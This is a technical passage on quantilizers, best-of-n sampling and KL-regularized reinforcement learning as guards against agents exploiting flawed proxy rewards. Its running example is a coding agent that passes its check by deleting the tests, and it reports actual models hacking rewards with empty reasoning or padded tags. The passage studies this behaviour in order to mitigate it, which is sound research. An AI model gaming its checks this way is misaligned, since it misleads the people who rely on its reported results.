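In January 2016 Taylor showed that quantilization is also the answer to a max-min problem. Let r(a) be the proxy reward. Suppose the designers know only that the proxy differs from the true objective by at most k on average under the base policy. An adversary picks the true objective within that limit. It gains nothing by making an action better than the proxy indicates, so its choice reduces to a non-negative overestimate c(a), and the agent solves

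max over π of min over c of Σ π(a) · ( r(a) − c(a) ), where c(a) ≥ 0 and Σ π₀(a) · c(a) ≤ k.

Adding one point of error to action a uses up π₀(a) of the adversary's budget and lowers the agent's expected reward by π(a). The adversary gets the most harm for its budget where π(a)/π₀(a) is highest, so it puts all the error there. The total damage is k times the largest density ratio, and the agent's problem becomes

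max over π of { Σ π(a) · r(a) − k · max over a of π(a)/π₀(a) }.

Suppose the agent decides to let the largest ratio be 1/q. The damage is then fixed at k/q, and the best it can do is to maximize the proxy under that cap, which means acting as a q-quantilizer. All that remains is to choose the q with the highest guarantee,

E_q[r] − k/q,

where E_q[r] is the quantilizer's average proxy reward. Taylor also lets the agent decline to act, for a value of 0. It should do so only if no quantilizer has a positive guarantee.

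In the coding example k is 0.6, the proxy's average error under the base policy if D is worth −50.

| q | Chance of D | Proxy reward | Truth if D = 0 | Truth if D = −50 (also the guarantee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1% | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2.54 | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 3.35 | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.70 | 2.70 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | −50.00 |

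The best guarantee is 1.34, at q = 0.5. Admitting a lower-scoring plan raises the guarantee as long as the plan's proxy reward is above the current guarantee. With only D and C, the guarantee is 0.35. B scores 2, so admitting it raises the guarantee to 1.34. A scores only 1, so admitting it would lower the guarantee. If q is below about 0.40, the guarantee is worse than the base policy's.

Randomizing is essential here. An agent that always takes plan a can guarantee only r(a) − k/π₀(a), which among the four plans is highest for B, at 2 − 0.6/0.30 = 0. When actions vary continuously, as in steering a robot, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss from always taking it has no limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this problem also affects methods that choose the one action with the best weighted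 sum of reward and similarity to human behavior.

The guarantee is cautious because it rests on so few assumptions. Always choosing C earns 3 in every version of the example, more than twice the quantilizer's 1.34 in the bad case, but the designers can rely on this only if they know that the proxy is right about C. If they know only that k = 0.6, the entire error could fall on C, which would then be worth 3 − 0.6/0.19, or about −0.16. Max-min over listed objectives can use what the designers know about particular plans, while a quantilizer protects them when they lack such knowledge.

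The designers still need a value for k. They could run the base policy, have people judge the results carefully, and compare those judgments with the proxy. But k may come almost entirely from rare actions. In a sample of 100 plans, there is a 37 percent chance that none deletes the tests, in which case the designers would estimate k at zero. They would need about 300 plans for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one deletion. If they see a deletion but assume it is worth 0, they would estimate k at 0.1 and choose q = 0.2. If deletions are really worth −50, the agent then earns 0.35, which is worse than the base policy but far better than −50.

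### When the proxy can also be too low

Carey's version of the problem instead assumes a bound on the net error, so actions the proxy underrates can offset actions it overrates. If the true objective never exceeds the proxy, the guarantee is the same as Taylor's. If it can exceed the proxy by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q.

In the coding example with q = 0.5, the reduction is c itself, so the quantilizer's lead over the base policy, 1.34 against 1.17, disappears once c reaches 0.17. This can happen because hidden benefits in the base policy's usual behavior can offset hidden harms of the same average size, and a quantilizer may keep the harms while dropping the benefits. Carey proves that quantilization loses its advantage if the true objective can exceed the proxy without limit. In that case, only copying the base policy has any guarantee when losses are also unlimited,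 while the best guarantee when losses are limited comes from either copying the base policy or maximizing the proxy.

Taylor's guarantee still holds because her k limits the average size of the error, without letting benefits cancel harms. Where the proxy underestimates the true reward, the outcome can only be better than promised. But designers may set k too low if they measure it by comparing the base policy's average proxy reward with its average true reward, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in those averages.

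### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and travel forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores indefinitely.

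The base policy in each task came from recorded human play, with 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy reward, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The proxy maximizers failed in the expected ways. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks.

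Quantilizers compare less favorably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q did little better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more accurate for the maximizers than for the imitator.

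The theorem applies to only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball, because the true reward there never exceeds the proxy. Carey notes that a trained quantilizer learns from only a sample of the base policy and only approximates the top fraction. Sample size may explain part of the pattern, since the top 1 percent of recordings is about 38 runs for Hopper and about 4 for Video Pinball. In Hopper, people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so selecting on the proxy picked out good demonstrations.

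### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that observe the wrong reward in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They first prove that no agent can do well without some assumption about the errors, because for any true reward there is an opposite one that, with a suitable pattern of corruption, produces the same observations.

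They then assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that at most m of the S states are corrupt, and that good states are common. Specifically, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states must have a reward of at least δ, for every δ. Their quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In the worst case, all m corrupt states are among the candidates and are worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is then at least

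δ · ( 1 − m/((1 − δ) · S) ).

The guaranteed reward is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/S), where it equals (1 − √(m/S))². If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt (m/S = 0.001), the quantilizing agent loses at most about 6 percent of the possible reward. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of it, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence, because it may settle on a reward value that a corrupt state also produces.

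Everitt and colleagues compare this randomization to shuffling the input to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most inputs but slow on a few. Shuffling protects against someone who deliberately supplies a slow input. Randomization helps similarly because a maximizer's search leads it to exactly the corrupt states. It would not help if those states were scattered by chance.

Other kinds of randomness may not help. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that picks an action at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that picks one of the two states at random will end up there half the time. The same problem would arise if a coding agent wrote a thousand slightly different scripts for deleting the tests and sampled uniformly from all its plans. Sampling each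 plan in proportion to how likely people are to choose it avoids this, because listing more variants of a plan doesn't make people more likely to carry it out.

In a small grid world, the corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, while each goal tile was worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.009, an agent that chose actions randomly but favored higher-valued ones averaged 0.11, and the quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With one goal tile, the quantilizers averaged only 0.05 to 0.38. The theorem's recommended threshold, δ = 0.8, gave the lowest average, but a grid with one goal violates the assumption that good states are common. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent makes one random choice and keeps to it.

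The simple version works only if the agent can stay in one state and keep collecting reward. Everitt and colleagues also define a general version, which samples among policies that get their reward from different states, but they say it is impractical because it must evaluate every policy.

### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling also bounds the density ratio relative to the base distribution. It can select an answer only if that answer appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's base probability. So the ratio never exceeds n, and the expected value of any non-negative cost grows at most n-fold.

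*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n picks a given answer when there are no ties. Let F be the share of the base policy's probability on answers that score no higher than the given answer, and F⁻ the share on answers that score strictly lower. Best-of-n picks the given answer with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. In the coding example, best-of-2 picks D 2 percent of the time, C 34 percent, B 39 percent and A 25 percent.

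| Rule | Largest possible ratio | Proxy reward | Truth if D = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 2 | 2.54 | 1.34 |
| Best-of-5 | 5 | 2.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 5 | 3.35 | 0.35 |

Best-of-2 deletes the tests almost as often as the 0.5-quantilizer but earns less, because it sometimes picks A. Quantilizers score higher under the same cap. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a random answer from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 91 percent for n = 10. A 0.1-quantilizer beats it 95 percent of the time when there are no ties.

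They also show that ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which many papers use as the KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. For n = 100 the formula gives 3.62 nats, while the true divergence in the coding example is 2.87. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but an agent that always deletes the tests is only 4.61 nats from the base policy.

The two methods differ mainly when the agent draws more samples. For best-of-n, more draws loosen the cap. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, best-of-n's loss of true reward grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error, up to a ceiling. The proof uses a bad answer, much like plan D, that best-of-n chooses whenever it is drawn.

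*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a rule that caps the density ratio at M regardless of the number of draws. The agent draws N answers from the base policy, keeps the top N/M by proxy reward, and returns one of them at random. With 1,000 draws and M = 2, for example, it picks at random from the best 500. However large N becomes, the agent is at most M times as likely as the base policy to return any given answer. As N grows, the method approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and its win rate by the proxy's ranking is never more than 1/N below that quantilizer's. Sriraman and Block derive the rule by maximizing proxy reward minus a penalty on density ratios above M, and prove that the solution is to sample from the top 1/M of the base policy.

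However, they also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal, and they expect it to remain the usual method where performance doesn't need to hold up as n grows. Both results concern how often an answer beats one from the base policy, so they are more relevant to writing quality than to rare disasters. By that measure, a plan worth −50 is no worse than a plan worth 0, because both lose to every honest fix.

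Developers can also soften best-of-n by choosing at random among the draws, with higher scores more likely. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation. Like a quantilizer, the method is meant to keep one overestimated score from determining the choice, but it has no sharp cutoff.

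### Costs hidden in ordinary actions

Taylor herself raised a problem with the assumption that ordinary behavior is safe. Small human actions may have large, unforeseeable consequences, with harms and benefits that roughly cancel. Suppose that 1 percent of ordinary code changes will eventually cause a fault that does 100 units of harm, and another 1 percent will prevent such a fault. These effects cancel on average under the base policy, but in the worst case, the top 10 percent of changes by proxy reward include all the harmful ones and none of the helpful ones. A 0.1-quantilizer would then make a harmful change 10 percent of the time, causing 10 units of harm on average.

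The worst case occurs only if the proxy favors the harmful changes. If the proxy score is unrelated to these distant effects, the quantilizer selects harms and benefits in equal proportion and they still cancel. This lack of a relationship is plausible for a routine bug fix, but less plausible when an agent can predict the distant effects and its proxy rewards some of them. Errors that the base policy makes constantly are a separate problem, because no rule anchored to that policy can remove them.

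### Tasks that people rarely accomplish

The guarantee is also weak when q has to be very small. Suppose another plan, E, is a deep repair that scores 20 but that programmers find only once in 10,000 attempts. To choose E half the time, the agent needs q = 0.0002. The other half of the time, it chooses D, the next-best plan by the proxy, and deletes the tests. With k = 0.6, the guarantee is a useless 15 − 3,000.

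Quantilization therefore suits tasks where doing somewhat better than people usually do is enough. It cannot safely produce plans far beyond what people would come up with, because the base policy almost never generates them. Designers can sometimes make the task easier instead of lowering q. If they supply good tools and cap the proxy at a level that many ordinary plans reach, a smaller q brings no further proxy reward, so they have no reason to use one.

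*Embedded Agency* points out that lowering q is tempting because it seems to improve performance, but it also raises the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. In the coding example, an observer who never sees a deletion would see each reduction in q down to 0.2 as an improvement, since the agent would choose C more often. Below 0.2, the remaining gains in proxy reward come entirely from deleting the tests.

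### Comparison with a limited maximizer

One critic argues that a quantilizer is in effect a perfect maximizer restricted to short strategies. If a maximizer must write its strategy in n bits and the base distribution favors short computer programs, any strategy it picks has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well. Conversely, the maximizer could be given a fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. The first 2ⁿ or so will probably include one from the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and the maximizer needs only about n bits to give its position in the list. The two therefore do about equally well, up to a constant number of bits. On this view, people who doubt that limiting an AI's output makes it safe should doubt quantilizers too.

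The comparison works for proxy reward, but a quantilizer's safety depends on its base policy. A maximizer that uses n bits to name a position in a list of 2ⁿ random draws is choosing the best of 2ⁿ. If the draws come from a human base policy, the density ratio is capped at 2ⁿ, which gives a guarantee of the same form as the quantilizer's. With n = 1, the coding agent deletes the tests 2 percent of the time. If the draws are arbitrary short programs, there is no reason to think a typical one is harmless, so the cap gives little protection. The objection is therefore strong against quantilizing over all possible strategies but weak against quantilizing over human ones with a moderate q.

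A quantilizer might also build a maximizer. MIRI replies that a satisficer has good reason to do this, since a maximizer's results will surely be good enough, but a quantilizer will avoid it if it is very unlikely under the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy, so if programmers respond to a task by launching an unrestrained optimizer once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000. But optimizers are ordinary tools in machine learning, so the base rate could be much higher for some tasks. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

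### Cutting off the very top

If the highest-scoring plans are the most suspicious, an agent could discard the top 1 percent of the base policy's probability and sample from the next 19 percent. In the coding example, it would always choose C and earn 3, whatever D is worth.

The max-min argument doesn't favor skipping the top plan because it assumes nothing about where the errors are. Skipping that plan gives up proxy reward, and the adversary can move the error to the remaining plans. If the designers have evidence that the proxy's errors grow quickly toward the top of its range, the argument is too pessimistic, and a rule that excludes the top plans can have a better guarantee. If they know the full distribution of both true values and errors, they don't need to randomize, because they can calculate which proxy score has the highest expected true value and choose a plan with that score.

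These rules depend on details that designers rarely know well. Suppose programmers delete tests 2 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, and C is correspondingly rarer. Discarding the top 1 percent then removes only half of D's probability, and the agent deletes the tests in 1 of every 19 attempts. If D is worth −50, the agent's average true reward is about 0.21. Small mistakes about how often extreme errors and successes occur can change the best cutoff considerably. An ordinary quantilizer needs only a value for k, though it earns less than these rules when the designers know more.

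### Building one

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a 2026 comment thread on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. For a single answer from a language model, though, Sriraman and Block's sampling method already works if q is moderate and the original model is a reasonable base policy. Finding one answer in the top fraction q takes on the order of 1/q draws, so q = 0.5 needs only a few, while q = 0.000001 needs about a million, which is usually impractical.

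Quantilization is harder to apply to agents that act over many steps. The cap has to apply to whole plans, because a sequence of individually common actions can be one that no person would carry out. Sampling whole plans means running or simulating each one to the end before scoring it. If both the reward and the hidden cost are sums over the states that the agent visits, designers can instead cap the ratio of occupancy measures and find the best policy by linear programming. This method requires a complete model of the environment, which developers of language-model agents do not have.

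## KL-regularized reinforcement learning as a robust rule

Rather than sampling whole plans and discarding most of them, developers of language models more often use a rule that fits into ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent may still take any action the base policy takes, but it loses reward for moving away from that policy. It maximizes

E_π[ r ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the proxy reward, π₀ is the base policy and λ is the weight on the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. For a language model, the training program usually adds the penalty one token at a time, as λ times the gap between the two policies' log-probabilities for that token. The reward itself normally arrives at the end of the answer.

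The best policy has a simple formula. Define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ).

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = λ · ln( π\*(a)/π₀(a) ) + λ · ln Z. If we substitute this for r, the objective becomes

λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on the agent's choice, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy. It multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

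In the coding example with λ = 10, the factor is e¹, or 2.72, for deleting the tests (plan D) and 1.35 for the best honest fix (plan C). After rescaling, the chance of D rises from 1 to 2.3 percent.

| λ | Chance of D | Proxy reward | Truth if D = 0 | Truth if D = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.0% | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 1.84 | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.93 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
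| 5 | 5.0% | 2.22 | 1.72 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 37.3% | 4.99 | 1.26 | −17.41 |
| 1 | 96.8% | 9.75 | 0.08 | −48.30 |

If D is worth −50, no value of λ improves on the base policy. At λ = 10 the agent's policy is only 0.009 nats from the base policy, but the agent still reward hacks, earning 0.58 instead of 1.17.

The penalty does limit density ratios when the proxy's range is limited. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies image generators, points out that with rewards of 0 and 1 the optimal policy makes no image more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as the base model does. In general the cap is e^(R/λ), where R is the proxy's range. A KL-regularized agent therefore has a guarantee like the quantilizer's, but it earns less for the same chance of choosing D. A quantilizer with q of about 0.44 would choose D exactly as often as the λ = 10 agent does, and would earn more, with 2.61 by the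 proxy and 1.25 in the bad case. The difference comes from how the two treat the honest fixes. A quantilizer considers only how plans rank, so it drops A almost as readily as it keeps D. The KL-regularized agent's exponential weighting depends on the size of the scores, and a one-point gap between A and B changes their odds by only about 10 percent.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. The reward acts as evidence about which outputs are desirable, and λ sets how strong that evidence is. Training approximates the posterior with a neural network. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories.

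On this reading, the penalty has a purpose even when the reward is perfect. Without it, maximizing reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among texts that tie. A language model trained this way loses fluency and variety, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They also note that methods outside reinforcement learning that fit a target distribution work about as well, and conclude that the recipe succeeds more because it fits a distribution than because it maximizes reward.

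The reading also separates the choice of a target from the problem of reaching it. Designers who know that deletion is forbidden can remove D from the base policy and leave the other plans in their original proportions. That target earns 1.69 whatever D is worth, more than any row of the table above achieves when D is worth −50. Designers who don't know this have to rely on the scores, and Bayes' rule doesn't protect them if the scores are wrong. At λ = 10, D's score counts as twice as much evidence in its favor as C's does, and the update includes no check on whether a score of 10 for a rare plan is credible. KL regularization treats the proxy as direct evidence about actions, whereas inverse reward design treats it as evidence about what the designers want and so can allow for the proxy being wrong in unfamiliar situations. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence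 Algorithms*, describes training on human feedback as the same exponential tilting and argues that it can amplify the misspecification when the learned reward is poorly aligned with true quality.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why measured reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as λ.

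### The penalty as an adversary

A second reading connects the penalty to worst-case choice. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL-regularized agent behaves as if an opponent could alter its rewards within limits. The argument uses convex duality, which rewrites a curved function as the highest of many straight lines. The KL penalty is a convex function of the agent's probabilities, and each straight line corresponds to one way of changing the rewards. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a. Then

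λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = max over Δ of { Σ π(a) · Δ(a) − λ · ( Σ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) − 1 ) }.

The first sum is the damage to the agent, and the rest is the price the adversary pays. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ(a) to zero gives π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ), so the worst change is

Δ(a) = λ · ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ).

The adversary lowers the reward of every action that the agent takes more often than the base policy does, and raises the reward of every action it takes less often. Putting this Δ back into the formula makes the price zero, because the probabilities π(a) sum to 1. The price can therefore be replaced by a fixed limit, and the agent's problem becomes

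max over π of min over Δ of Σ π(a) · ( r(a) − Δ(a) ), where Σ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

This is max-min over an uncertainty set of reward functions. The proxy, the base policy and λ determine the set's members, so nobody has to list them, unlike in the earlier examples.

For the coding agent at λ = 10, the worst case looks like this:

| Plan | Proxy reward | Agent's probability | Adversary's change | Worst-case reward |
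|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 45.9% | +0.85 | 1.85 |
| B | 2 | 30.5% | −0.15 | 1.85 |
| C | 3 | 21.3% | −1.15 | 1.85 |
| D | 10 | 2.3% | −8.15 | 1.85 |

After the adversary's changes, every plan has the same reward, as is typical of equilibrium in games. Ortega and Lee (2014) first proved this in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. If one plan still had a higher reward, the agent would choose it more often, which would raise its density ratio and let the adversary lower its reward further. This continues until the agent has nothing to gain by shifting. This also explains why the agent randomizes. If it always chose D, D's density ratio would be 100 and the adversary could lower D's reward by 46 points.

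### What the guarantee covers

For any altered reward r′ in the set, the agent's policy satisfies

E_π[ r′ ] ≥ E_π[ r ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

At λ = 10 the right-hand side is 1.85. The agent earns only 0.58 if D is worth −50, so this objective must lie outside the set.

The true objective lies outside the adversary's set for every λ. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so the limit on the adversary implies Σ π₀(a) · Δ(a) ≤ 0. This means the base policy's average must be at least as high under the altered reward as under the proxy, so the adversary can make D worse only if it makes other plans better. In the coding example, the honest fixes keep their values and D falls, which lowers the base policy's average from 1.77 to 1.17. The set excludes even the milder objective under which D is worth 0.

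That is an awkward result for a designer whose main fear is that the proxy overrates something. A quantilizer's adversary can overstate the value of any plan, as long as the average error under the base policy stays within a limit k. The KL adversary's constraint allows no net overestimate. The designer can allow one by accepting a weaker guarantee. If Σ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) equals some K > 1, the guaranteed value falls by λ · ln K. For D at −50 and λ = 10, K is 5.02 and the guaranteed value falls by 16.1, to −14.3, which is a valid bound but not a very useful one.

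The set also limits how far any one reward can fall. However much the adversary raises the rewards of the other actions, it can lower the reward of action a by at most λ · ln(1/π₀(a)). For D that limit is 4.6λ, so a drop of 60 points is possible only when λ is above 13. At λ = 20, the adversary could lower D by 60 points if it raised each honest fix by at least 4.3 points. Rare actions can lose more than common ones, which fits the idea that a proxy is least reliable for actions people seldom take. But the limit grows slowly, and an action a hundred times rarer than D could lose only another 4.6λ.

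For an agent that acts over many steps, the limit on the adversary applies separately in each state. The adversary can make one action worse than another but cannot make a whole state worse without compensation. The insulin policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained failed because of the states it reached, as its ordinary doses led to dangerous glucose levels. Under a penalty on the occupancy measure, which Brekelmans and colleagues also analyze, the adversary can shift reward between states.

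### The grid world and related proofs

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the adversary in a small grid world. The agent gets 5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping in water, and its base policy moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. They trained the agent at three penalty strengths λ and plotted the worst-case change to each move's reward. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down toward the water. The agent with the strongest penalty withstands the largest changes but has the lowest regularized value. The agent with the weakest penalty nearly always takes the obvious path and has little protection. The adversary can lower any move's reward by at most λ · ln 4, or about 1.4λ, because the base policy gives each move a probability of one quarter.

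Several groups reached parts of this result earlier. Ortega and Lee considered a single decision, with an adversary that is penalized exponentially for lowering the agent's reward. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka extended the argument to many steps and to any convex penalty. They proved that the regularized policy is also optimal, without regularization, for the worst-case reward function.

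Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly, which leads to the same policy as a KL penalty toward a uniform base policy. In one test, they trained a simulated robot to push an object to a goal, then put a barrier in its path. The randomizing policy had learned many routes and often got around the barrier, while a standard policy nearly always hit it. This robustness required a fairly large bonus. The set of rewards to which the policy is robust had some odd features, which Brekelmans and colleagues trace to leaving out the base policy. With a plain randomness bonus, even the worst-case changes raise rewards, and a larger bonus can appear to make the agent less robust. Measuring divergence from a base policy removes both problems without changing the optimal policy.

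Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction, starting from a set of rewards that the designer wants to guard against and deriving the matching penalty. This suits a designer who knows what could go wrong. They also show that a standard planning method converges as quickly with reward uncertainty as without it, so this kind of robustness adds little computation. For the KL penalty, their approach yields the same worst case as Brekelmans and colleagues found, but a smaller set of rewards.

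### Multiplier preferences with the sign reversed

The formula for the KL-regularized agent closely resembles the one for multiplier preferences.

| | KL-regularized agent | Multiplier preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | π₀, over actions | q, over states of the world |
| Who changes it | The agent | Nature, as the adversary |
| New probabilities | proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) | proportional to q(s) · exp(−u(s)/θ) |
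| Resulting value | λ · ln E[ exp(r/λ) ] | −θ · ln E[ exp(−u/θ) ] |

Replacing λ with −θ turns one value into the other. The agent shifts probability from a starting distribution toward good outcomes, while nature shifts it toward bad ones, and both incur a penalty for each nat of KL divergence. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives one formula for both values, (1/α) · ln E[ exp(αU) ]. As α goes from minus infinity through zero to plus infinity, the result goes from the minimum of U through the average to the maximum.

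The formula, applied to the base policy's proxy rewards, gives 1.85 for the agent at λ = 10, 1.77 for the plain average and 1.71 for nature at θ = 10. The chance of D is 2.3 percent after the agent's tilt and 0.4 percent after nature's.

The two rules have similar algebra but protect against very different errors. Multiplier preferences protect against wrong odds on listed objectives, so a small enough θ makes the agent reject D if one of those objectives scores D at −50. KL regularization protects against errors in the scores of actions. It needs no list, but it covers only errors that leave the average score under the base policy unchanged. On its own, the penalty can limit how much the agent favors D, but it can't make the agent reject it. However large λ is, D remains at least as likely as under the base policy, because the tilt always favors the plan with the highest proxy score.

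The two rules can work together. In the decision trees of Ortega and colleagues, each node has its own α, which is positive where the agent chooses and negative where it distrusts its model of the world. They use a negative α for the composition of Ellsberg's unknown urn. Suppose the coding agent assigns a 10 percent chance to D being worth −50 and distrusts those odds with θ = 100. Multiplier preferences then value D at 2.10 instead of the proxy's 10. If the agent uses this value and tilts toward high values with λ = 10, it deletes the tests 1.04 percent of the time and earns 1.21 in the bad case. That is slightly more than the base policy earns and about twice what the agent earns with the same λ and the raw proxy. Most of the protection comes from revising D's value, which requires someone to have thought of the bad case beforehand.

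### Which training recipes keep the penalty

The KL penalty remains standard in training on human preferences, where a learned model provides the reward. Its use varies more when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for such tasks, compares several answers to the same prompt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO, as used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes a KL penalty toward the base model. The image generators in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* were also trained with GRPO and a KL penalty.

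*DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training reasoning models, drops the KL penalty. The paper argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, whereas preference training should adjust a model without moving it far. *DAPO* also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. Research experiments often omit the penalty too. The main runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, set its weight to zero.

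Dropping the penalty because the reward is verifiable assumes that passing the check means doing the task. This assumption is sound for a mathematics problem with a known answer, where the check is nearly the true objective. It is weaker for the coding agent, which can pass a program's check for a clean test report by deleting the tests.

Some evidence indicates that the penalty matters less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. It cites a finding that, at the same distance, explicit penalties yield more proxy reward but no more true reward. The standard training algorithm also restrains each update, so training without an explicit penalty is still partly restrained.

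Some developers keep a tiny KL penalty to stabilize training. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without one and that a weight of 0.0001 prevented this. The model also hacked its reward by leaving its reasoning section empty, and when the developers added a reward for length, it sometimes padded its answers with extra tags. A weight that small offers almost no robustness to errors in the reward, because a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by e^10,000.

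The KL penalty can still help to choose among answers with equal rewards. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to C and D and 0 to A and B. As λ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base policy restricted to C and D, which picks C 95 percent of the time and D 5 percent. This is the 0.2-quantilizer. With no penalty, every mixture of C and D gets the full reward, and nothing in the objective keeps deletions rare. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes a related case for the penalty as a way to specify which of the many reward-maximizing policies the developers want.

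Other recipes keep the penalty but move its reference point. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why a fixed reference can slow learning. They construct a problem in which the base model finds a best answer about once in six tries, yet standard policy-gradient training needs exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward. Average reward rises throughout, but the policy first moves toward merely good answers and nearly stops producing the best one. A penalty toward the base model does not prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has become rare. Periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy solves the problem by allowing a strong penalty at each stage. Huang and colleagues identify such resets in the ProRL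 and DeepSeek recipes, and implicit ones in the methods behind the Kimi models. They also find little consensus among leading open recipes on basic choices such as the training objective.

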